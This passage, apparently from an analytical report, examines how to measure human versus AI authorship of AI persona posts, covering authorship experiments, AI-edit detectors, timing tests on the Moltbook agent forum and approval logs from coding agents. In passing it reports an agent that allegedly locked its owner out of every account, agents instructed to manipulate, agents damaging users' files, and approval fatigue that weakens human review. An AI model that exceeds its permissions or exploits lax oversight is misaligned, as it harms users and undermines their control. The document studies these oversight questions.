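| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured shares correlate at 0.98 across the six rows, but a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. A 10-point difference between rows in the predicted share went with a difference of only about 6 points in the measured share, and the measured share for weak students with the strong system was nearly four times the predicted one.

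These students would have done better if they had always followed the light. With the system's help, they scored 2.0 for telling defective items from intact ones on the scale Douer and Meyer used, while the system alone scored 2.3. Part of their 46 per cent share was therefore error. A high human share does not mean the human improved anything, and an operator who often overrules a model may be making its behaviour worse.

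The self-ratings averaged the answers to three questions, such as whether the student had relied more on the system than on their own judgement. The ratings correlated with the measured shares at 0.943, so these students had a good idea of which system left them more to do. But in Douer and Meyer's analysis, the ratings depended more on the student's opinion of the system than on the student's actual share. If the same is true of people who run AI personas, an operator with a low opinion of the model will tend to overstate their own part.

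Other people may judge quite differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alert signals that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time, and checking by hand holds up production for fifteen minutes. The cheapest policy is always to follow the alert, so the operator's responsibility under ResQu is zero. The researchers then gave five employees a fictional case in which an operator follows a false alert and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator in the group assigned the fictional operator little responsibility, while the shift supervisor and two managers assigned full responsibility.

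Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The supervisor also had a reasonable argument, since the shift manager in the story had filled that container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The zero describes a policy over thousands of alerts, but the supervisor was judging one morning when the operator could have found out more.

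### Hiding information from one side

Psychologists faced a similar question about authorship in the 1990s. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person with little or no speech as they point at letters or type. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* recounts how the method seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in people with cerebral palsy, autism or intellectual disability. Some messages, including allegations of sexual abuse in the United States, reached the courts, which made it urgent to know who had written them.

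The usual test controls what the helper knows. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, describes an experiment published by Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz in 1993. A T-shaped screen let the experimenters show the typist and the helper pictures that the other could not see, and the pair then typed what the picture showed. In some trials only the typist saw a picture, and in others both saw the same picture or different ones. The typists also tried the task without a helper.

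The pairs typed the right name only when the helper had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the pairs correctly named only pictures that the helper had seen and the typist had not, so the knowledge in the messages came from the helpers. The trials with matching pictures rule out the explanation that the screen or the strange setting had stopped people from typing.

Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators seem genuinely unaware of their role and are surprised by the evidence. Even a sincere account from the person closest to the process was therefore very weak evidence. In its *Statement on Facilitated Communication, 1995* (1995), the Association for Behavior Analysis called the method discredited and its use unethical.

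Some researchers still dispute how far this conclusion extends. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* tracked the gaze of nonspeaking autistic people as they pointed to letters on a board that an assistant held. Their speed, timing and habit of looking at a letter before pointing to it suggested to the researchers that the participants were choosing the letters themselves. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions* found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's writing styles in texts produced with physical support. Both findings count against the view that the typist is always passive. Neither method can replace the screen, though, because a message can contain what only the helper knew even when the typist looks at the letters first or leaves traces of their own style. The second study states that its analysis cannot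 determine who supplied the content.

The same design would work for a curated AI persona. The experimenter would put one fact in the model's input, show the operator a different one, and look for each in the published posts. For example, Pilchard's model might read a forum thread about a harbour while the operator sees a version about a lighthouse. A forum could do this by sending different versions of a page to the agent software and the operator's browser, though it would need the operator's consent to do so ethically.

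The kind of fact determines what the test detects. If the operator's version contains a random five-digit number, the chance that any of twenty drafts includes it by accident is about 1 in 5,000. If the number appears in a post, the operator almost certainly typed it, either into the post or into a prompt. But if one draft in twenty mentions lighthouses, an operator with twenty drafts can usually find one to post without typing anything. An experimenter who used both kinds of fact could therefore tell writing from selection, because an operator who only selects would raise the rate of lighthouse mentions but almost never produce the number.

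The test would miss an operator who selects for something unrelated to the planted facts, such as bluntness. It would also be easier to cheat than the original, because an operator usually knows whether they are typing and could stop during the test to look uninvolved.

### Tracing words in mixed writing

An experimenter who records everything a chatbot suggests can trace phrases instead of planting facts. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, did this in two randomised experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant. The instructions promised some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality.

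The researchers split each finished text into overlapping sequences of consecutive words and looked for each sequence in the assistant's earlier replies. A sequence counted as the AI's if it first appeared in a reply, and as the participant's if it was already in the prompt that led to that reply. They call the AI's share of the sequences "adoption".

For the camera pitches, median adoption was 0.87 among people writing for quality and 0.67 among those writing for originality. Both groups had the same model and product, and people were assigned to them at random, so the difference came from their goals. In both experiments, most participants either kept most of the AI's phrasing or used very little of it.

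The adoption score depends on the length of the word sequences. Jo and Raghavan used ten words for the stories and three for the much shorter pitches. Pilchard's post, in which the operator changed "I do not mind" to "I have started to mind", is an extreme case. Five of the nine three-word sequences in the published post come from the draft, so its score is 0.56. Neither of its two ten-word sequences does, so at that length its score is 0. Sequence length matters less for longer texts. Among the stories, scores based on different sequence lengths correlated at 0.94 or higher, so the ranking of participants hardly changed. But counting Pilchard's words, however accurately, would not show that the operator had reversed their meaning.

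Outside an experiment, the assistant's replies are usually missing, so a detector has to work from the finished text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate how much an AI had edited a human text. They took texts written before the release of large language models in 2022, had AI models edit them using about 300 different instructions, and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. The detector learned to predict that difference from the edited version alone. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI detectors.

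EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 per cent accuracy. It scored 90.4 per cent on a related measure that weights the three classes equally. That score fell to 86.6 on emails, which its training data did not include, and to 85.0 on text from an unfamiliar model. The best rival scored 72.7 on the main test.

EditLens was trained on human text edited by AI, whereas an operator who edits a persona's posts is changing AI text. Thai and colleagues also tested it on AI outputs that human experts had revised. The score fell in 88.9 per cent of documents, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an AI revised AI text, the average change was only −0.05, so the detector seems to respond to the human contribution and not to editing in general. However, the drop varied widely between documents, with a spread of 0.30. A detector like this could help compare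 two operators over hundreds of posts, but its score for a single post is a poor guide to how much a person changed.

A single score also doesn't show where the changes are. A text in which an AI completely rewrote one paragraph can get the same score as one in which it slightly adjusted every sentence. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then measures scope (how much of the text is affected) separately from intensity (how heavily that part was edited). Multiplying the two gives an overall score that correlates with EditLens at 0.91 to 0.94. This score falls when people edit AI text and hardly changes when they edit human text.

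*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that older methods based on general features of style do less well at detecting AI editing. AI editors leave more specific traces. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times, but none of the study's fourteen style features captured such words. An operator who knew this could quickly delete them.

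None of these tools can detect selection, since even a perfect detector would classify a draft picked from fifty and posted unchanged as entirely AI-generated. Adoption scores can't detect it either. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, 23 people asked for at least three full drafts, and anyone who had copied the best one unchanged would have scored close to 1.

### Who feels like the author

After the writing task, Jo and Raghavan asked participants how they had used the assistant. Many said they had treated an AI draft as a starting point and adapted it to their own taste or voice. Participants with high adoption said this too, and reported a sense of ownership although much of the wording was the assistant's. Those with low adoption more often said the drafts were poor, or that they objected to using AI for creative writing at all.

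The first group were not necessarily mistaken to feel like authors, even though the machine wrote most of the words. They had decided what to ask for, rejected what they disliked and judged when the text was finished. Their sense of authorship may have rested on these real choices, which adoption does not measure because they added no words to the text. The facilitators in the typing experiments had the opposite experience, since they supplied all of the content of the messages but felt that somebody else had written them. People's sense of authorship evidently can differ from how much of the text they produced.

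The students in the factory simulation judged their share much better, perhaps because their task was simpler. They made one decision at a time, saw the system's output separately from the rectangle, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone running an AI persona has none of these advantages, because drafts, prompts and edits become hard to separate over weeks and there is no correct answer to compare them with. An operator's claim that "I barely touched it" or "it was really me all along" is therefore weak evidence, even when the operator is honest.

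### Running the same situation again

A more direct experiment would rerun the process many times from the moment before a post appeared, with the same model version, persona file, memory files, forum thread and wake-up message. It would compare three conditions. In the first, the curator works as usual. In the second, the model's first draft goes straight to the forum without a curator. In the third, the software produces as many drafts as the curator would have had, and a random number generator picks one. If the curator approves or refuses single actions, the generator refuses the same proportion at random. Editing has no obvious random counterpart, so the experimenter would compare each chosen draft with and without the edit.

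The third condition separates the curator's judgement from the procedure around it. If the drafts are independent, a random pick from twenty should look like a first draft, and the second and third conditions should agree. A difference between them would show that the procedure itself affects the output. The model might write more provocatively when its context shows that earlier proposals were refused. Any remaining difference between the curator's picks and the random picks is due to the curator's choices.

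In Pilchard's case, one draft in twenty mentions the off switch, and the operator posts such a draft whenever there is one. The subject would come up in 5 per cent of runs with either no curator or random choice, and in 64 per cent with the operator. Selection would therefore account for 59 of the 64 percentage points, or about 92 per cent of the mentions in the operator's runs. With the same drafts and the operator's fixed rule, the operator's share under ResQu would be zero.

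The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. About ten in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 64 per cent. Picking the most alarming of ten drafts can raise a rate of 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, and detecting that difference would take about a thousand runs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The curator would have to read more than ten thousand drafts, and would get tired or start to remember them. Sharing the work among several curators with the same instructions would help, but the result would then reflect the instructions more than the original operator's taste.

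Some studies have used parts of this design. Wheeler and colleagues tested typists with and without a helper in 1993, but not with a helper who acted at random. Douer and Meyer varied the abilities of the person and the machine but always included both. Jo and Raghavan compared the assistant's first full drafts with the finished texts and found that, on measures of meaning and style, the drafts were 43 per cent more similar to one another than the finished texts were. This is close to comparing texts with and without a curator, except that a person had also written the prompts for the first drafts. None of these studies ran all three conditions, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so for a public AI persona.

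Jo and Raghavan have released their participants' conversations with the assistant and snapshots of each text taken every five seconds. Another researcher could send the logged prompts to the same model, GPT-5 mini, collect several answers to each, pick among them at random and compare the results with what the participants submitted. For most public personas, only the operator has the records needed for this.

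## Telling human from automatic activity on Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It looked much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but only agents were supposed to write there while people watched. An operator registered an agent and confirmed ownership with a post on X. The agent then read and wrote through the platform's API. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

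In the first week, readers saw agents discuss their own consciousness, preach a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, declare humanity obsolete and talk of a secret language. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this activity the "most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* repeated a story about an agent that was told to "save the environment" and allegedly locked its owner out of every account until somebody unplugged it. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on a 2017 chatbot experiment at Meta that caused a similar stir, told Fortune (2026) that such episodes tell us "more about ourselves than the bots".

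### What the database showed

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers found a database key in the code Moltbook sent to every visitor. The key gave access to the whole database, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents, so anyone who found it could post as any of them. The researchers also edited an existing post to prove that they could. Even without this flaw, a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request, because Moltbook had no way to check that an AI was involved.

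The database listed only about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But this ratio counts registered agents, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million had posted by 2 February. The ratio also doesn't show who wrote the posts, since an owner could let 88 agents run by themselves or dictate every word that a single agent posts.

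The flaw showed that people could write as agents, but not how often they did. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Ning Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, quotes that verdict and objects that the institute treated the difficulty of attribution as a conclusion.

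### A test based on timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to tell human from automatic activity by when agents post. OpenClaw agents act when a timer triggers them, and Moltbook's instruction file for agents, SKILL.md, set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasons that an agent left to its timer will post at fairly even intervals. An operator can type "post something now" at any hour, which makes the intervals uneven.

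Li uses the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. It has no unit, so an agent that posts every twenty minutes and one that posts every six hours can get the same score. Li drops gaps shorter than a second as duplicates, and excludes comments because agents can reply immediately when another user mentions them.

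Suppose two agents each post six times in twenty hours. The first leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours, which average 4 hours with a standard deviation of 0.63, so its coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.16. The second leaves four gaps of 1 hour and then one of 16. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6 and the CoV is 1.5. Li would count the first agent as autonomous because its CoV is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced because its CoV is above 1.0.

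The full data cover 55,932 agents that posted during the fourteen days up to 10 February. Only 9,838 of them had the five posts that Li requires to score an agent.

| CoV of the gaps | Li's label | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

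On this count, 15.3 per cent of the scored agents were autonomous and 54.8 per cent human-influenced. An earlier analysis of about ten days, which required only three posts, had given 26.5 and 36.8 per cent. Part of the difference arises because an agent with three posts has only two gaps, and the CoV of two gaps can't exceed 1 (or 1.41 with the sample standard deviation), so few such agents could count as human-influenced. The autonomous share also varied with the period, from 9.2 to 47.9 per cent, when Li moved a window across the data. Li's explanation is that longer observation reveals more irregularity, while newly registered agents push the share up.

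### Irregular agents with nobody at the keyboard

An agent that wakes at regular intervals may still post irregularly, because by Li's own description it looks at the forum on each visit and decides whether to post, comment or do nothing.

Suppose that nobody ever prompts Pilchard, and that it posts at random on one wake-up in five. If p is the chance of a post at each wake-up, the average gap is 1/p wake-ups and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives

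CoV = √(1 − p).

For p = 0.2 this is √0.8, or about 0.89. Pilchard would therefore fall near the top of the mixed group on Li's scale, although no person was involved. To score below 0.5 in the long run, an agent of this kind would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. If it woke every four hours, that would be more than 63 posts in fourteen days, whereas the average author in Li's data posted about four times. At OpenClaw's default interval of thirty minutes, it would have to post more than 36 times a day.

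Random skipping alone doesn't raise the long-run CoV above 1, but a change of pace can. Suppose half of Pilchard's gaps come from busy spells, when it posts on one wake-up in two, and half from quiet spells, when it posts on one in twenty. The average gap is 11 wake-ups, the standard deviation is 16.5 and the CoV is 1.5. Such spells could occur without anyone prompting Pilchard if the forum was lively and then became dull.

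Technical trouble has a similar effect. Wilson and colleagues woke their thirteen agents every twenty minutes, but some sessions ran into server or platform limits and had to be restarted by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. The researchers controlled the timing of these restarts but did not choose what the agents said. *Form Without Function* reports irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, even though they acted at machine speed.

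*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of how agents on Moltbook describe themselves, makes the general objection to Li's rule: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." Irregularity is indeed only evidence, since many mechanical causes produce uneven gaps. But regularity can settle only what triggered a post, not who wrote it, because a person can write a fixed message and set a timer to post it at regular intervals.

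Something like this seems to have happened with a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the same block of code for creating the token 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and treats it as one coordinated operation. In Li's analysis of topics, 64 per cent of a group of 156 posts about creating CLAW tokens counted as autonomous. The timing may well have been automatic, but a person almost certainly decided to promote the token.

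Irregular timing can reveal that a person prompted an agent, but not what the prompt contained. An instruction to "post something" and a fully dictated post can produce the same irregular timing. Any record of when an agent acted, including MJ Rathbun's activity log, has this limit.

Timing is better evidence of coordination. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the 405,707 comments collected in the first period, nearly all of them on 5 February. When at least two of the four commented on the same post, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents are unlikely to comment so close together across 877 posts, so a single script probably ran all four accounts. This finding did not use the CoV, which is calculated without comments.

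### Checks against other evidence

Li did not know for certain which posts people had prompted, so the error rate of the CoV rule is unknown. Li acknowledges this and looks for supporting evidence in other signals that should accompany human involvement, such as promotional language and owner accounts with no followers.

In the first analysis, these signals agreed weakly with the timing. The owners of 18.3 per cent of the most regular agents had no followers, compared with 28.5 per cent for the most irregular. The average score for suspicious content, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 for the most regular agents and 0.118 for the most irregular. In the full data the agreement disappeared. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both content and ownership, and the link with content was not statistically significant.

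Li took the early agreement between the signals as validation and now takes the lack of agreement as a sign that they measure separate aspects of human influence. That may be true, but the comparison is a weak test if either result counts in the method's favour. The abstract still reports that the signals converge. Li also states in one place that a language model had analysed the content of 0 per cent of posts in the full data, and in another that it had analysed 100 per cent. In an author's note, Li reports working under extreme time pressure with AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

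### The shutdown

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. By the time it returned on 3 February, its staff had reset every agent's login token. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects two groups differently, as a researcher's intervention would. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. With the other signals gone, this difference is the main support for the method.

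Li gives two incompatible accounts of which agents needed a person in order to return after the outage. In the introduction, Li writes that regular agents had to wait until their operators noticed the outage and logged them in again. In the discussion, Li contrasts agents that needed a human to log them in with agents that were operating autonomously. If the reset covered every token, the first account must be right, and every agent needed a person. In that case, the agents that returned early were the ones with the most attentive operators, but someone who checks on an agent every hour may still let the model write all of its posts.

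More seriously, the outage itself raises the score. Every agent that posted both before and after it has one gap of at least 44 hours, and Li describes no step that removes this gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for all fourteen days, apart from the outage, and whose operator renewed its token as soon as the site was back, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its average gap would be 4.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 4.6 and a CoV of 1.02, so it would count as human-influenced despite its perfectly regular posting. An agent with the same rhythm but only ten four-hour gaps would score 1.5.

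Agents that came back in the first six hours would therefore tend to look irregular whoever was running them. Agents that posted only before or only after the outage have no such gap, and they pull down the overall figure. Some of the contrast between 87.7 and 36.9 per cent may be real, but confirming that would require recalculating the scores without the outage. The 36.9 per cent also comes from the first analysis. The share in the full data is 54.8 per cent, which would make the contrast smaller.

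Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. Li reports that the site went down at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere, Li gives the start as 1 February, which would make the outage 44 hours. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found a 41.7-hour gap in a public archive of the platform, which suggests the later start. If that is right, Li's "before" period, which ends on 31 January, leaves out the last day of normal activity. Li also counts 101 comments from the four linked accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline under either start date.

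### Tracing six viral themes

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post or comment, then looked up its author's timing class.

| Theme | Earliest match | Timing of its author |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January | Irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January | Very irregular |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January | Very irregular |
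| Hostility to humans | 30 January | Mixed (0.88) |
| Agents talking about "my human" | Not stated | Too few posts to score |
| Secret languages | Not stated | Too few posts to score |

No theme began with an agent that Li classed as autonomous, and Li concludes that the dramatic content was mostly human performance. But only four of the six agents that started the themes had a score. If 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous and these four were picked at random, the chance that none is autonomous is 0.847⁴, or 51 per cent. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if human involvement had no effect on which themes went viral.

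The keywords are also broad. "Existence" and "awareness" counted as consciousness talk, and "humans are" counted as hostility. The earliest match for consciousness was a post comparing error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks the post is too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the agents ran on trained language models, which produce such comparisons easily. The first agent to use a word also doesn't necessarily cause others to use it. The search found 9,955 instances of consciousness talk, and many could have arisen independently.

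Crustafarianism, a religion with five tenets and a lobster god, is the most persuasive case for human authorship. Its founding post included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", which sounds like somebody's joke or sales pitch, though a model with a playful persona file could also have written it. Zhang and colleagues described the religion as emerging organically, but they did not test where it came from. They leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data.

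After the restart, hostile content fell from 0.43 to 0.14 per cent of posts in the first analysis, and Li infers that it had depended on people who now had to set up their agents again. Talk of "my human" fell from 17.2 to 7.0 per cent over the same period. Li attributes this second drop to the outage interrupting automatic suggestions from SKILL.md, which had suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". We can't tell from the size of a drop which explanation is right. Li's inference about hostile content is also in tension with the shutdown argument, because if human-run agents came back first, the content that people were behind should have come back first too, but it shrank in Li's data.

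Looking for the original post was simpler and worked better for some of the most famous examples. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, did this for several viral screenshots. Li recounts that some led to people's marketing accounts and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. A missing post is much firmer evidence than uneven timing, but only about the screenshot in question.

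### Other researchers, same platform

Several studies of Moltbook start from the assumption that Li set out to test. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop. *Agents in the Wild* starts from the rule that people can't post directly, although Wiz had shown that in practice they could. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) acknowledges that it could not verify that all content came from autonomous agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like, whoever produced it, which is the safest position for anyone using these data.

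Researchers who did look for signs of people drew opposite conclusions from the timing of activity. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. Luo and colleagues measured how evenly posts were spread over the 24 hours of the day, got 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, and took this as evidence of automation. The two findings are compatible, because the evenness score would still be 0.982 if twelve hours of the day each had twice as many posts as the other twelve.

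Neither pattern shows who was writing. Many agents run on their operators' own computers, and a timer stops when somebody closes the laptop, so a fully automatic agent can go quiet at night. People spread across many time zones can also produce nearly even total activity around the clock.

Eziz searched the first week's activity for the four-hour rhythm. On a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all of it at the same point), the activity scored 0.03, and four hours did not stand out among the possible rhythms. This doesn't refute Li, because if the agents' timers started at different moments, their rhythms would cancel out in the total. Eziz could not check each agent's rhythm separately because the archive doesn't record when each one woke.

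Luo and colleagues came closest to replicating Li's result. They applied Li's threshold of 1.0 to agents they had matched with their owners' accounts on X, and it flagged 2,142 of 10,659 agents as human-influenced. That is 20 per cent of the total, but only 4,197 agents had the three posts needed for a score, and the rule flagged about half of those, close to Li's 54.8 per cent. A second rule, which looked for human habits such as few posts overnight and more than twelve hours of continuous inactivity, flagged only 942. Getting a similar share with the same formula on the same platform shows that the calculation is repeatable, but not that people were behind the flagged agents' posts. The second rule's lower count suggests that the number flagged depends heavily on the definition used.

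Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether agents resemble their owners. They compared 43 features of the agents' posts and the owners' tweets, from topics to punctuation, and found significant correlations for 37. The correlations were small, and the largest, for the use of capital letters, was 0.17. After they removed the agents that Li's rule had flagged, 32 of the 37 correlations remained significant. They conclude that hidden human posting does not explain the resemblance, and suggest that agents pick up their owners' traits through everyday use.

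That conclusion depends on the rule being accurate, since removing the wrong agents would leave the hidden human posters in. Either way, agents that pass the timing test still carry traces of particular people. One comparison modestly supports Li's idea. When Luo and colleagues split the scored agents at the median CoV, the irregular half matched their owners on 32 features and the regular half on 26. Operators may be somewhat more involved with irregular agents, but the difference is far too small to classify individual agents.

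### Agents with known instructions

Researchers learn more from agents whose set-up they know. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook, and according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, its posts read much like the others on the site. Alexander also pointed out that Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of the agents, has a documented tendency to drift into talking about consciousness when copies of it converse. One agent is a small sample, but its posts and Claude's known tendency are enough to explain at least one of Li's six themes without a human author.

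Knowing an agent's instructions can also suggest that its behaviour came from a person. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* names two agents, "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan", as the most prolific manipulators on the platform. Michael Riegler, one of the report's researchers, said that somebody had instructed them to behave that way. An operator can write such an instruction into the persona file once and never touch the agent again. The agent may then post exactly on schedule, and Li's test would class its posts as autonomous.

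Li suggests controlled experiments in which the researchers know which agents people are prompting. One could give two groups of agents the same model and persona file, leave one group to run on its timer, and have people prompt the other whenever they chose. The share of each group with a CoV above 1.0 would give the rule's error rates for the first time. To study authorship as well, the researchers would have to vary what people typed, from "post something" to a finished text, and save the prompts.

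## How often people step in: records from deployed agents

Li had to infer what Moltbook's operators had done from the timing of posts, because the forum has no record of what people type to their agents. Companies that run agent software log the user's instructions, the actions the model proposed, and the user's approvals, refusals and interruptions. Most of the published figures come from coding agents, which write and run software for a user, so they are only indirect evidence about personas. But they suggest how much involvement to expect from an operator when nothing else is known about them.

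### Approvals and interruptions

The broadest source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where its researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from its public API, which customers use to connect Claude to their own software. In the API data, the researchers could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and they randomly sampled 998,481 of these. They could not read the material themselves because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude classify it and checked the results against internal data where possible.

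By default, Claude Code at that time asked the user to approve each action, but users could turn on full auto-approve, which let the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20 per cent of the time, and at 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

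That is plausible, but the comparison is partly between different people. It includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who work for the agent's developer aren't typical users, but even they still stepped in about three times a session.

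### What "human in the loop" covers

On the public API, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it found no involvement. A transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. Claude could easily make this mistake when classifying the transcripts of a persona that answers strangers all day.

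The label also covers very different acts. Suppose Pilchard proposes a post about seaweed and the operator clicks "yes" without reading it. The operator then rejects Pilchard's next proposal and tells it to write about the off switch. Both posts had a human in the loop, but the model would have published the first anyway, and the operator chose the subject of the second.

Users reject plans far more often than permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the rate at 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so the average decision about a plan carries about five times as much information as one about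 a permission.

Most commands are routine and a careful reader would accept them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But when Anthropic compared manual review with an automated check, the manual reviewers missed most of the harmful actions.

Logs don't show whether someone read a prompt before accepting it, so researchers have to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The action developers most often approved this way was access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, which an agent needs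 to post on a forum. These are self-reports, and people may well understate a habit they know is careless.

Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A request to publish a post is easier to judge, provided the prompt shows the whole text. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

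An operator who approves 97 per cent of a persona's drafts can hide a subject that comes up in fewer than 3 per cent of them. But if 5 per cent of the drafts are about the off switch, rejecting 3 per cent of all drafts can raise that subject's share of the published posts only to about 5.2 per cent.

In many sessions, no person now approves individual actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. That month, the company also began making an automated check the default on several plans. When the check blocks an action it classes as risky, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In logs of sessions that use the check, an approved action may therefore have been approved by an AI system rather than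 a person.

### Corrections, context and plans

People seem to influence agents more through what they type than through the approval button. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, close to the rate for newer users in Anthropic's data. After about 46 per cent of prompts, they waited for the agent to stop and then typed a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. In total, users pushed back about half the time, so counting only interruptions would miss roughly nine-tenths of the pushback.

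The finished code shows little of this intervention. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that went into the project, so someone reading it might conclude that nobody had intervened. Yet users pushed back about as often in those sessions as in others. Users also threw out about 30 per cent of what the agents wrote. This discarded code resembles an operator's rejected drafts, which are preserved only in the log.

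Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, give a more detailed account of what people do when an agent gets stuck. They collected 769 task records from 56 people who worked with agents on the AI model the paper is named after. Participants were asked to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task and how the work got past it, and they gave usable answers for 588 tasks.

| How the work continued | Share of tasks |
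|---|---|
| A person added context or clarified the request | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| A person helped in another way, such as coordinating resources | 2.2% |
| A person took over the work | 0.7% |
| The agent recovered alone | 23.0% |
| The difficulty remained unresolved | 1.0% |

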